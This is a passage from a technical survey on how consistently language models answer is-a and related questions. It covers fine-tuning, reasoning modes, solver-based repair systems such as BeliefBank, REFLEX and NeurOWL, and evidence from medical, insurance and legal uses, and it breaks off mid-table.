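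For is-a questions, the method nearly closed the gap in Gemma 2 2B, raising the correlation from 76.4 to 94.2. An overall correlation can be high just because both roles separate true pairs from false ones, so the correlations within each group are more informative. The correlation rose from 54.8 to 87.5 among true pairs and from 45.1 to 89.0 among false pairs. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the overall correlation to 86.7 but lowered the correlation among true pairs to 40.0.

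The correlation still rose from 75.9 to 93.3 when the test shared no concepts with the training data. It also rose with three other sets of wordings, though to lower values, between 76.6 and 92.0.

The validator became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones. Its score, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 97.0 to 93.5. The poodle example suggests a reason. Before training, the validator correctly favoured yes, but the generator gave "mammal" a low score, perhaps because people seldom complete that sentence with such a broad word. Following the generator would make the validator less confident in its correct answer.

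The downsides were larger when Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model on other tasks. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, trained separately on each task. The accuracy columns show how often the generator ranked correct answers among its top 100 words and, for the first two tasks, ranked incorrect answers outside the top 100.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator accuracy before | Generator accuracy after |
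|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-a relations | 76.4 | 94.2 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Synonyms in context | 58.4 | 76.6 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Trivia questions | 19.4 | 56.8 | 88.6% | 44.5% |

On trivia questions, the validator also accepted only 39.8% of correct answers after training, down from 63.7%. Training had made the model more consistent but much less useful. Llama 3.2 3B (2024) lost little generator accuracy on the trivia and last-word tasks, so this tradeoff is not inevitable.

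Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator. For is-a relations, this raised the correlation less, to 87.1, but it raised the generator's accuracy to 90.2%. The reverse version may therefore be better for concept hierarchies if the aim is correct answers as well as consistent ones. The later method from Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also trains the generator to follow the validator, but corrects for how common each answer is. Training Gemma 2 9B (2024) without that correction hurt both consistency and the generator's performance.

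A correlation of 94.2 does not show that a model follows the rules of a hierarchy, since it could rank every pair identically in both roles and still break transitivity. Other methods train models on such rules directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one called LoCo-LMs, which rewards a model for giving high probability to sets of beliefs that satisfy stated logical constraints. *OntoTune* (2025) trains a model on a medical ontology, which made it 19.45% better than the original model at finding broader terms for medical concepts. This gain in accuracy does not show whether the answers contradicted each other less often.

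### Reasoning before answering

Writing out its reasoning could help a model notice that a pediatric surgeon must be a medical specialist, because every surgeon is one. It could also make the model's answers vary more, since different reasoning can lead to different answers.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a poor test of the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in other training as well. DeepSeek R1 had judged its own examples more consistently than DeepSeek V3, but in Ji and colleagues' test on hard is-a questions they made almost the same number of errors, 15 and 16 in 80 answers. That comparison was also biased against R1, because R1's earlier mistakes had helped determine which questions counted as hard.

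In Ranjan and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by 4.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 for DeepSeek R1 when the model first wrote out its reasoning. These gains are also hard to interpret, because the model saw all the options while writing but not in the baseline, and R1 reasons before answering anyway. The questions also came from medical exams rather than a hierarchy.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMap*, come closer by changing only the prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 mini (2025) a concept from one ontology and asked it to find the same concept in another or, if there was none, the closest broader one. The model chose either from five candidates or from a longer list that also included the candidates' parents, grandparents and children. The table shows how often it found the broader concept when that was the right answer.

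| Subject | Five candidates: direct | Five candidates: step by step | Longer list: direct | Longer list: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 13.2% | 14.9% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Drugs | 2.6% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 28.9% |
| Diseases | 36.2% | 40.0% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Food | 8.9% | 14.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in every case, and by about ten points for body parts and drugs when the list of candidates was longer. With only five candidates, the right concept may often have been missing from the list, in which case reasoning could not help. The low scores understate what the models know, because a true but more distant ancestor was marked wrong. Song and colleagues asked about each concept once, so they too measured accuracy rather than consistency.

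*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) provides the most direct test by switching reasoning on and off in a single model, Qwen3 32B (2025). It uses hierarchies of invented things. In a constructed example, Kitylus and Deraws are both kinds of Atool, and Atools are made of titanium. The model is then told that Deraws are not made of titanium. Kitylus are on a different branch, so the model should still conclude that they are made of titanium.

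On updates like this one, which should not affect the answer, reasoning raised accuracy from 89.3% to 99.8% in small hierarchies and from 68.3% to 93.9% in large ones. In large hierarchies, the model rarely switched to a wrong answer after the update (1.3% of the time without reasoning and 2.6% with it), so most of the improvement must have come from correcting answers that were already wrong before the update.

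Reasoning also helped Qwen3 32B revise its answers. Across the inheritance tests, where a new fact reversed the correct answer, the model kept its first answer 22% of the time without reasoning and 0.4% of the time with it.

These are accuracy scores, but they bear on consistency more than most. The things are invented and the prompt states all the relevant facts, so a wrong answer conflicts with something the model has just read. The scores don't measure contradictions between answers given from memory in separate conversations, which IBM's clusters test. No published experiment appears to have tested the same model on such clusters with and without reasoning.

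Disabling a model's thinking mode also doesn't always stop it from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) still visibly reasoned in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions with thinking mode disabled. This leftover reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions, which most tests of hierarchies use, so comparisons between reasoning on and off should be most reliable on those questions.

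Reasoning does not guarantee that a model's answers will be consistent. Sadhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini (2025), a reasoning model, on chains of general rules with exceptions, such as "red objects are generally cubic". When a new fact overturned a conclusion the model had accepted, it withdrew the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. When asked immediately afterwards how the new fact affected the conclusion, it correctly answered 95.4% of the time that the fact had weakened it.

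## Logical reasoners that check or revise answers

Developers can leave a model's prompt and training unchanged and add a program that stores its answers, checks them against explicit rules and resolves any conflicts. Tests of this approach measure the model and program together, since the model by itself is as inconsistent as before.

### Answers with weights

Much of the later work builds on *BeliefBank*, the 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues. It uses Macaw (2021), a question-answering version of Google's T5 model. The system records each answer as a "belief", which consists of a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). Each rule also has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. A rule that dogs have tails might have a weight of 0.8.

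The measure of inconsistency is

τ = (number of rules violated) / (number of rules that apply).

A rule applies if the system accepts its "if" part, and the system violates it by also rejecting the "then" part. τ is the fraction of applicable rules that the system violates, and consistency is 1 − τ. In a constructed example, a system accepts that a swallow is a bird, is a fish, has wings and has gills, but denies that it is a mammal. The rules are that birds have wings, birds are not fish, fish are not birds, fish have gills and mammals have fur. The last rule doesn't apply. The system violates the second and third of the other four, so τ and consistency are both 0.5.

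### Finding the cheapest repair

The system chooses which answers to change by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem. It looks for the set of true and false labels that minimizes the total weight of flipped beliefs and broken rules.

Suppose that the model has said that a swallow is a bird (0.9) and that a swallow is a fish (0.6), and that a rule of weight 1.0 says nothing is both. There are four possible outcomes:

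| A swallow is a bird | A swallow is a fish | What this overrides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The rule | 1.0 |
| True | False | The fish belief | 0.6 |
| False | True | The bird belief | 0.9 |
| False | False | Both beliefs | 1.5 |

The second outcome has the smallest penalty, so the solver changes "a swallow is a fish" to false. If the rule had a weight of only 0.5, breaking it would have the smallest penalty and the contradiction would remain. Kassner and colleagues used separate data to set the balance between the rules and the model's confidence.

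The solver has no independent information about swallows, so it can also resolve a contradiction incorrectly. If we add a belief that swallows have gills (0.5) and a rule of weight 1.0 that anything with gills is a fish, the correct outcome requires flipping both mistaken beliefs, for a total penalty of 1.1. Flipping only the bird belief has a penalty of 0.9, so the solver selects that instead. The resulting answers, that a swallow is a fish, has gills and is not a bird, are consistent with each other but all false.

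Something similar happened in the 2021 experiment. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also said that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules weakly linked such traits to cats. Together, these traits and rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

More often, the related answers helped. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

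### What BeliefBank achieved

The test data covered 85 animals and plants, with 12,525 facts labelled true or false and 2,612 rules. Of the rules, 1,836 were implications such as "dogs have tails", and 776 were mutual exclusions between two categories. Macaw answered the questions in ten batches. Some versions of the system also added three of the model's earlier answers about the same animal or plant to the prompt, chosen either at random or by how strongly they would clash with a yes or a no to the new question.

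The table shows the results after the last batch. Accuracy is an F1 score.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With random earlier answers | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| With relevant earlier answers | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With the solver and relevant earlier answers | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The high consistency of the last two systems is unsurprising, because the solver is designed to avoid the same rule violations that the measure counts. The gain in accuracy is more interesting, but the test favoured the solver. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the facts by hand and used the same rules to derive the other labels, so enforcing the rules moved the model's answers towards the labels used to score them.

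The method also suited the kind of mistake Macaw made. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusion rules, which prevent something from being two incompatible things at once, are good at removing such errors. The models that IBM tested in 2025 mostly made the opposite mistake, denying links that Wikidata contains, and exclusion rules would do little to correct that.

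Putting earlier answers in the prompt could spread mistakes. When the prompt included the wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog. In a small trial, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first batch. This raised final accuracy and consistency by two points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### Letting the model supply the rules

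BeliefBank needed people to provide its rules. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that gets the rules from the model instead. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows.

1. The system turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for reasons that would make the statement true. The model might say that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle.
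3. It asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the statement.
4. It repeats this for the reasons themselves, up to a set depth, and adds the negation of every statement.
5. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest way to make the answers agree.

In the ice example, the model accepted both reasons and the inference but denied that heating ice leaves a puddle. The solver correctly changed that answer to true.

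The model was Entailer (2022), a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another, and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

The most useful rule was the simplest, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Leaving it out lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4% on development questions, while leaving out the rules the model supplied lowered it only to 93.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from catching direct contradictions.

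The effects on accuracy probably differ because BeliefBank's rules came from people and contained information that Macaw lacked or failed to use, whereas REFLEX had only the model's own answers to work with. REFLEX therefore could not detect errors that were consistent with one another. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, the solver had failed to correct a false belief in about 30%. For example, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver labeled as true the claim that deltas provide fresh water. In about another 30%, the model had not produced a rule needed to answer the question.

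Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tried a related method on newer models. They wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access control, each with five to eight related questions. The models labeled each statement as following from the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. After each answer, a solver checked whether all the answers so far could be true together. If not, the solver identified a group of conflicting answers, and the model was prompted to revise.

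The share of case files with no contradiction rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The main tests used DeepSeek R1 (2025), gpt-oss-120b (2025), Qwen2.5 72B (2024), Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Mixtral 8x22B (2024). The share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17–19%, so the models did not avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" more often. Accuracy on single questions changed little.

When choosing between repairs, the system first tries to keep as many earlier answers as possible. This preference is questionable because a mistake on the first question could force changes to correct answers later. BeliefBank's solver treats old and new answers alike.

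### Repairing an order

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested relations simpler than is-a. They asked 12 models which of two works of art or historical figures came first, where American cities and states lie relative to each other, and how people in an invented family are related. Like strict inclusion, "before" is transitive and can't hold in both directions.

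For the questions about time, a program draws an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for every answer. If the arrows form a loop, the answers contradict each other. The program then ranks the items and counts the arrows that point backward. Finding the ranking with the fewest backward arrows is NP-complete, so the program uses an approximation and may overstate the inconsistency.

| Model | Works of art | Ancient figures | Recent figures |
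|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

The models answered about each pair in both orders, but the score divides by the number of pairs, so these percentages are about twice the share of answers that conflict with the ranking. DeepSeek R1's 3.7% for works of art, for example, means that 7 of its 380 answers conflicted. The ancient figures included obscure medieval poets, so some of the inconsistency there may come from guessing.

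The family questions gave the models ten facts that determined the whole family tree, so the scores on these questions are error rates. They ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek V2 Lite (2024). DeepSeek R1, with an error rate of 9.8%, inferred that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

Lin and colleagues offer two ways to repair the answers. The graph-based method keeps the ranking and reverses every arrow that points backwards. The energy-based method gives each item a position x on a line and assigns every answer of the form "i comes before j" a cost of

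max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ).

The penalty is zero if j is at least one unit after i. The program moves the items gradually to reduce the total penalty, then reads the order from their final positions.

If a model's answers put A before B, B before C and C before A, the total penalty is at least 3 wherever the items are placed, because the differences in position cancel out. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A, with items one unit apart, both have a penalty of 3, so the method can't identify which answer is wrong from these three alone. It needs other answers, such as comparisons with a fourth item.

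When the researchers started with the true positions of the states and reversed a small share of the relations at random, the energy-based method recovered the truth almost perfectly. But the models' own mistakes were not random. Many models mishandled negative longitudes, which can reverse east and west for a whole set of places. If a model reversed every east-west comparison, its answers would form a consistent mirror image of the map, and neither method would have any inconsistency to repair.

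The energy-based method also performed poorly on the least consistent model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, with scores as high as 112%. A score above 100% means that more than half of the answers conflict with the chosen order, so reversing that order would have been better.

Neither method applies directly to concept hierarchies. Any two dates can be put in order, but most pairs of concepts, such as surgeon and hepatologist, have no is-a link in either direction. A repair program would need to decide which links to remove as well as which to reverse.

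### Filling gaps in an ontology

A reasoner can also be used to combine a language model's knowledge with an existing ontology. An ontology reasoner can establish that a link follows from the stated links, but when a link doesn't follow, it may be false or the ontology may be incomplete. *NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which is the case.

For example, an ontology might include the facts that cats are mammals and mammals are animals, but not that pet cats are cats. The system would then decide whether a pet cat is an animal in these steps.

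1. A reasoner checks whether the link already follows. Here it doesn't.
2. The system looks for a bridge, a concept that would connect the two. It tries the concepts directly below "animal" and directly above "pet cat", and asks the model about the link that would be missing, such as whether a pet cat is a mammal.
3. If it finds no bridge there, it searches the rest of the ontology for concepts with similar names or meanings.
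4. If that fails too, it asks the model the original question.

A successful search gives an answer and an explanation, for example that a pet cat is a cat, a cat is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal.

Yang and colleagues removed 5% of the statements from three large ontologies and tested whether NeurOWL could recover the lost links. They used Qwen3.5 9B (2026). The table compares NeurOWL with asking the model directly when the false links involved concepts close to the correct ones. All scores are F1, and the explanation scores also require every bridge the system names to be right.

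| Ontology | Link: model alone | Link: NeurOWL | Explanation: model alone | Explanation: NeurOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn (food) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| SNOMED CT (medicine) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Gene Ontology | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The test treats any link missing from the full ontology as false. Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) judged about 10% of the difficult links labelled false, across this data set and two others, to be valid or uncertain. Removing those links raised the scores slightly.

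In one successful case, the model answered no when asked whether a certain valve belonged under a broader concept. NeurOWL then found the valve's parent concept, whose name gave its location in the tear duct, and the model answered yes when asked whether the parent belonged under the broader concept. Because the ontology already placed the valve under the parent, the two answers violated transitivity, and NeurOWL resolved the contradiction by changing the first answer to yes.

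The system always resolves such clashes with a yes, because one accepted bridge is enough. This works when the model's usual mistake is to deny true links, but every additional candidate is another chance for a false yes. In one case, the model accepted a bridge between two different fish of the mackerel family, apparently because their names and positions in the hierarchy were similar. Most of the false yeses came from the wider search in step 3.

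NeurOWL was much weaker on links to complex concepts, such as "things that have a certain part", where its best score for complete explanations was 0.18.

### Reasoning with a contradiction

BeliefBank and REFLEX try to remove contradictions before anyone uses the answers. One reason is that in classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose a database contains both "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive". The first statement implies that Valium is addictive or Paris is in Spain. The second rules out Valium being addictive, so it follows that Paris is in Spain.

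Paraconsistent logics block this kind of argument, so a program can keep a contradiction and still reason sensibly about everything else. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) connect such a logic to a language model in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask the model separately whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it.

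| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | A conflict, or "glut" |
| No | No | Missing knowledge, or a "gap" |

The program queries the model several times for each question and stores the majority answer, so a later change of answer can't affect the reasoning. Allen and colleagues prove that connecting a model in this way preserves the logic's guarantees about which conclusions follow. The proof does not establish that the model's answers are accurate.

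The two-question method was tested on 800 question-and-answer pairs with six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. Its F1 score was about six points higher than when the models judged each answer true or false directly. But that score covers only the cases where the method gave a verdict, about 54% of the total, while the simpler method had to judge every case, including the hard ones. A fairer comparison would let the simpler method skip its least confident verdicts too.

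About 30% of the results were gluts, and the wording of the prompts probably contributed to this apparently high rate of contradiction. One version of the refutation prompt instructed the model to argue that the answer was incorrect, while the matching verification prompt instructed it not to look for faults. On one of the two question sets, these prompts produced gluts in 59% of cases for the GPT models, 53% for the Llama models and 20% for the Claude models. The differences may partly reflect how readily each model argues for its assigned side.

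The most relevant demonstration used property inheritance. Allen and colleagues wrote 200 facts about particular drugs and 28 general rules about drugs, some deliberately false, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, including that Valium, a benzodiazepine, is not addictive, and checked each one with GPT-4o (2024). It found 92 conflicts but could still reason with all 940 statements.

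For all 25 opioids, GPT-4o disputed the conclusion that the drug is non-addictive, which strongly suggests that the general rule behind those conclusions is wrong. A person could correct that one rule instead of 25 conclusions. But the paper reports only the number of conflicts, not the number of false conclusions that GPT-4o did not dispute, so the 92 conflicts do not show how reliable the check is. Someone else must also decide which side of each conflict is right, because the method does not.

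### Wrong rules and exceptions

A contradiction can also come from a faulty rule. BeliefBank's exclusion rules relied on the assumption that categories next to each other in a hierarchy never overlap, which is only roughly true. The rules that REFLEX got from its model included some fallacies. For example, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind keeping still for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

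*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes one way to catch such mistakes. A language model translates a written problem into formal rules, and a solver checks whether the rules can all be true together. If they can't, the system sends the smallest conflicting group of rules back to the model, which compares them with the problem's text. This is harder for general knowledge about concepts, because there is no single text to check it against.

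A sensible rule can cause errors if it has exceptions, as "birds fly" does. Suppose a model says that penguins are birds (0.9) and that penguins can't fly (0.8), and the rule that birds fly has a weight of 1.0. The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.8, is to conclude that penguins fly. Lowering the rule's weight to 0.7 would keep the correct answer about penguins, but it would also keep a mistaken answer, held with the same confidence, that robins can't fly. The measure τ would count both answers as violations. It would be better to write the exception into the rule. BeliefBank couldn't even give "birds fly" a lower weight than "birds have feathers", because it used one weight for all its forward implications and exclusion rules.

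### A consistent record with an inconsistent answer

A system can keep a consistent record and still give an answer that conflicts with it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) calls this "satisfiable drift". For example, a scheduling assistant may record that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and then put him on Tuesday's schedule. A solver that checks only the record will miss this conflict.

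Kawada tested four open-weight models from 2025 (Qwen3 8B and 32B, and gpt-oss 20B and 120B) on 816 puzzles that added new conditions over four to ten turns. Checking both the record and the answer, and returning problems to the model, raised accuracy by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best other method. Drift accounted for 98% to 100% of the remaining errors. Keeping a record without this feedback made two models slightly worse.

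The puzzles may exaggerate how common drift is. Their conditions never conflicted, so the record could become contradictory only if the system copied something wrongly. Contradictions should be more common in a system that stores a model's own claims about concepts. Such a system can avoid drift on simple yes-or-no questions by giving the user the stored answer instead of asking the model again.

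### The cost of checking

Logical inference can be very fast. In the drug example, deriving the 712 statements took 0.006 seconds, while checking them with GPT-4o took 4,272 calls and nearly eight minutes. REFLEX built a network of more than 350 statements on average for each question. Exact repair can also become slow as the number of statements grows.

Checking every pair of concepts in a large ontology is impractical. The copy of SNOMED CT that Yang and colleagues used has 364,352 concepts, which would require about 133 billion questions. For simple concepts, NeurOWL reduces the number of questions by asking about only the ten most promising candidates at each step. But a program that checks only nearby links can miss conflicts along longer paths, like the one that left "book" under "state" in the cleaned version of Wikidata.

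## Evidence from medical, insurance and legal decisions

Contradictory answers about a concept can do harm when someone acts on them. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues give the example of an insurance company whose policy covers "vehicles" and whose chatbot answers customers' questions. The chatbot should treat a van, a scooter and a cruiser motorcycle as vehicles, but not a child's tricycle. If it accepts a scooter in one conversation and rejects it in another, two customers with the same policy will get different answers about the same kind of loss.

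A category in an insurance contract can also differ from the everyday one. A bicycle is a vehicle in a general knowledge graph, but typically not under a vehicle insurance policy. A model learns the everyday category from ordinary text and has to set it aside every time it answers for the insurer. If it never does, it will tell every cyclist that they are covered. A test of consistency alone would not reveal the mistake, because those answers agree with each other.

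### Ten rules for medical staff

In 2024 Uceda-Sosa and colleagues tested this kind of application with ten simply worded rules about medical specialists. They asked 14 questions about each rule, two for each of seven terms such as "pediatrician" and "orthopedic surgeon". For each term, they asked whether the rule applied to every such specialist and whether every such specialist was allowed to do a particular thing. The nine models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

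| Model | Wrong answers (of 140) | Scenarios the paper calls inconsistent (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (2022) | 92 (65.71%) | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base version (2023) | 49 (35%) | 10 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (2022) | 34 (24.28%) | 9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (2023) | 32 (22.8%) | 8 |
| Flan-UL2 (2023) | 21 (15%) | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 21 (15%) | 6 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 21 (15%) | 6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | 19 (13.57%) | 6 |
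| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 19 (13.57%) | 4 |

One of the rules was "Only surgeons are required to work no more than four days per week." The matching question was whether every specialist of a given kind could work more than four days. The correct answer is no for surgeons and every kind of surgeon, and yes for pediatricians. These constructed answers show what a contradiction would do:

| Question | Answer |
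|---|---|
| Is every pediatric surgeon a surgeon? | Yes |
| Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon? | Yes |
| Is every surgeon allowed to work more than four days per week? | No |
| Is every pediatric surgeon allowed to? | No |
| Is every orthopedic surgeon allowed to? | Yes |

If a hospital used these answers to draw up its rosters, it would protect the pediatric surgeon's day off but could schedule the orthopedic surgeon for a fifth day, even though the rule applies equally to both. A manager who asked only about orthopedic surgeons would see one plausible answer and have no reason to doubt it.

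The last column of the results apparently counts every scenario that had both right and wrong answers. It is not a count of contradictions like this one, because a wrong answer need not contradict any of the others.

Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's 19 errors were also concentrated in four of the ten scenarios. If they had fallen at random among the 140 questions, nearly nine scenarios would have contained at least one. The model probably misread particular rules, or particular questions were unclear. One rule, for example, allowed only pediatric surgeons to perform surgery on patients under 18, but the question was who could "treat or operate on" them. A pediatrician can treat children without operating, so the right answer for pediatricians is unclear.

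Consistency about the hierarchy only loosely predicted success with the rules. Llama 2 13B was the second most consistent model on the question clusters, but five of the other eight models made fewer mistakes with the rules.

### More consistent models, more clinical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a link between consistency and errors that matter to patients. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI doctors had made in conversations with patients. For each mistake, the data record whether a given model makes the same mistake in a similar case.

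In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model labelled this a red flag and recommended contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The clinicians judged that the patient needed to speak to a neurologist the same day or go to an emergency department. In another case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness. The model attributed the symptoms mainly to anxiety and recommended emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared.

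The researchers chose 49 medical concepts from the labels attached to the mistakes, such as "triage", "epilepsy" and "bleeding-risk". For each model and concept, they calculated three numbers:

- the share of the concept's known mistakes that the model repeated, with a mistake that had several labels divided equally among them;
- the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, which averaged 90%;
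- its self-consistency, averaged over the twelve generate-then-judge tests.

This gave 440 model-concept pairs from nine of the ten models, mostly from 2025, that they had tested for self-consistency. They left out Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for exam accuracy. The coefficient was 1.116, so a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The p-value was 0.036 with two-way clustering, which allows for correlation between results from the same model or about the same concept. Models that did better on the exams repeated fewer mistakes (coefficient −1.732, p = 0.042).

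The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 440 pairs, because the comparison is effectively between nine models. The p-value of 0.036 comes from the usual formula, which assumes a large number of models. A common adjustment for having only nine (a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom) would raise it to about 0.07.

Within a single model, consistency about a concept had no clear relationship with the number of mistakes the model repeated about that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The scores for individual concepts were very noisy, so a relationship could still exist. Each score seems to rest on one trial of each of the twelve tests. Even if every model-concept pair had the same chance of passing each test, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to the observed 0.21.

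Much of the effect also came from one test, in which a model deliberately gives incomplete reasoning for a correct answer and should later recognise the gap. Without this test, the coefficient fell to 0.617 (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig note that the test resembles a common failure in triage, where a model gives advice that is broadly right but leaves out something urgent. But the direction of the association is surprising, since one would expect a model that notices gaps in its reasoning to leave out less.

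The first step of the test may explain this. A thorough model might write complete reasoning even when told not to, then correctly answer that nothing is missing, and the test would mark it as inconsistent. The same thoroughness would help it avoid omissions. Clinicians could check this by judging whether the "incomplete" reasoning really was incomplete.

The study is observational, as its authors emphasise. They did not make any model more consistent and then count its mistakes, so the result gives no reason to think reducing a model's contradictions would make it more dangerous. The nine models also differ in many other ways, including their training data and how cautious they are. In addition, the known mistakes came from AI systems, so a model that resembles those systems may repeat more of them for that reason alone.

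A model can be consistently wrong, though. Suppose a model always classes a sharp rise in seizures as something to deal with within a day or two. It will give the same advice however the question is worded, and will approve that advice when asked to check it. Because the check applies the same mistaken category, only an outside standard, such as a clinician's judgment, will expose the error.

### Is a trampoline "landscaping"?

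Courts often have to decide whether something falls under a word in a contract or statute. Many American judges start from the word's ordinary meaning, roughly what an ordinary English speaker would take it to mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit described putting such a question to chatbots. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and his insurance covered "landscaping", which the policy did not define. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints Newsom's opinion with comments.

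Newsom first tried dictionaries but found no single test for what counts as landscaping. Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways and lights, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered both decorative and practical changes to an outdoor space. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT replied that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard gave a broadly similar answer.

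Losey's title overstates the chatbots' role, because the court decided the case on other grounds. In his insurance application, Snell had denied doing "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom wrote separately to suggest that courts consider language models as one tool among several. He argued mainly that the models learn from a vast range of everyday writing, so they may capture how people ordinarily use words.

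ChatGPT's answer also shows that a small change in the relation, from *part of* to *a kind of*, can matter. Building a trampoline may be part of a landscaping project without being a kind of landscaping, just as a wheel is part of a vehicle but is not a vehicle. A policy that covers landscaping might cover everything done during such a project or only work that is itself landscaping, and the answer did not settle which.

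Newsom used chatbots again later that year, in a case about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. Lawyers are still debating the practice. A 2026 article in Colorado Lawyer on his *Snell* opinion warns that definitions from language models may influence how courts interpret insurance policies.

In an early test, *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) whether the word "vehicle" includes a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects. They ran each prompt 100 times because they considered the spread of answers more informative than a single best answer. They then compared the results with a survey of over 2,800 English speakers. Some prompts failed, and the best asked about beliefs and offered a graded scale instead of yes or no. This shows that a model's answers can be made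 to resemble people's on a word for which a survey exists, but for a new word, nobody would know which prompt to trust.

### Nine ways to ask about coverage

In *Prompting from the bench*, the largest published test of rewording in this area, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 insurance dispute scenarios based on real policies. In one, a policy covers damage to car "accessories", and an accident damages a navigation system in the car. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, using nine wordings that should all lead to the same decision. The models were GPT-4 (2023) and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral and Gemma families (2019 to 2024).

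The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each wording led to the less common of the two decisions for a given model and scenario.

| Wording | Answer that means "covered" | In the minority |
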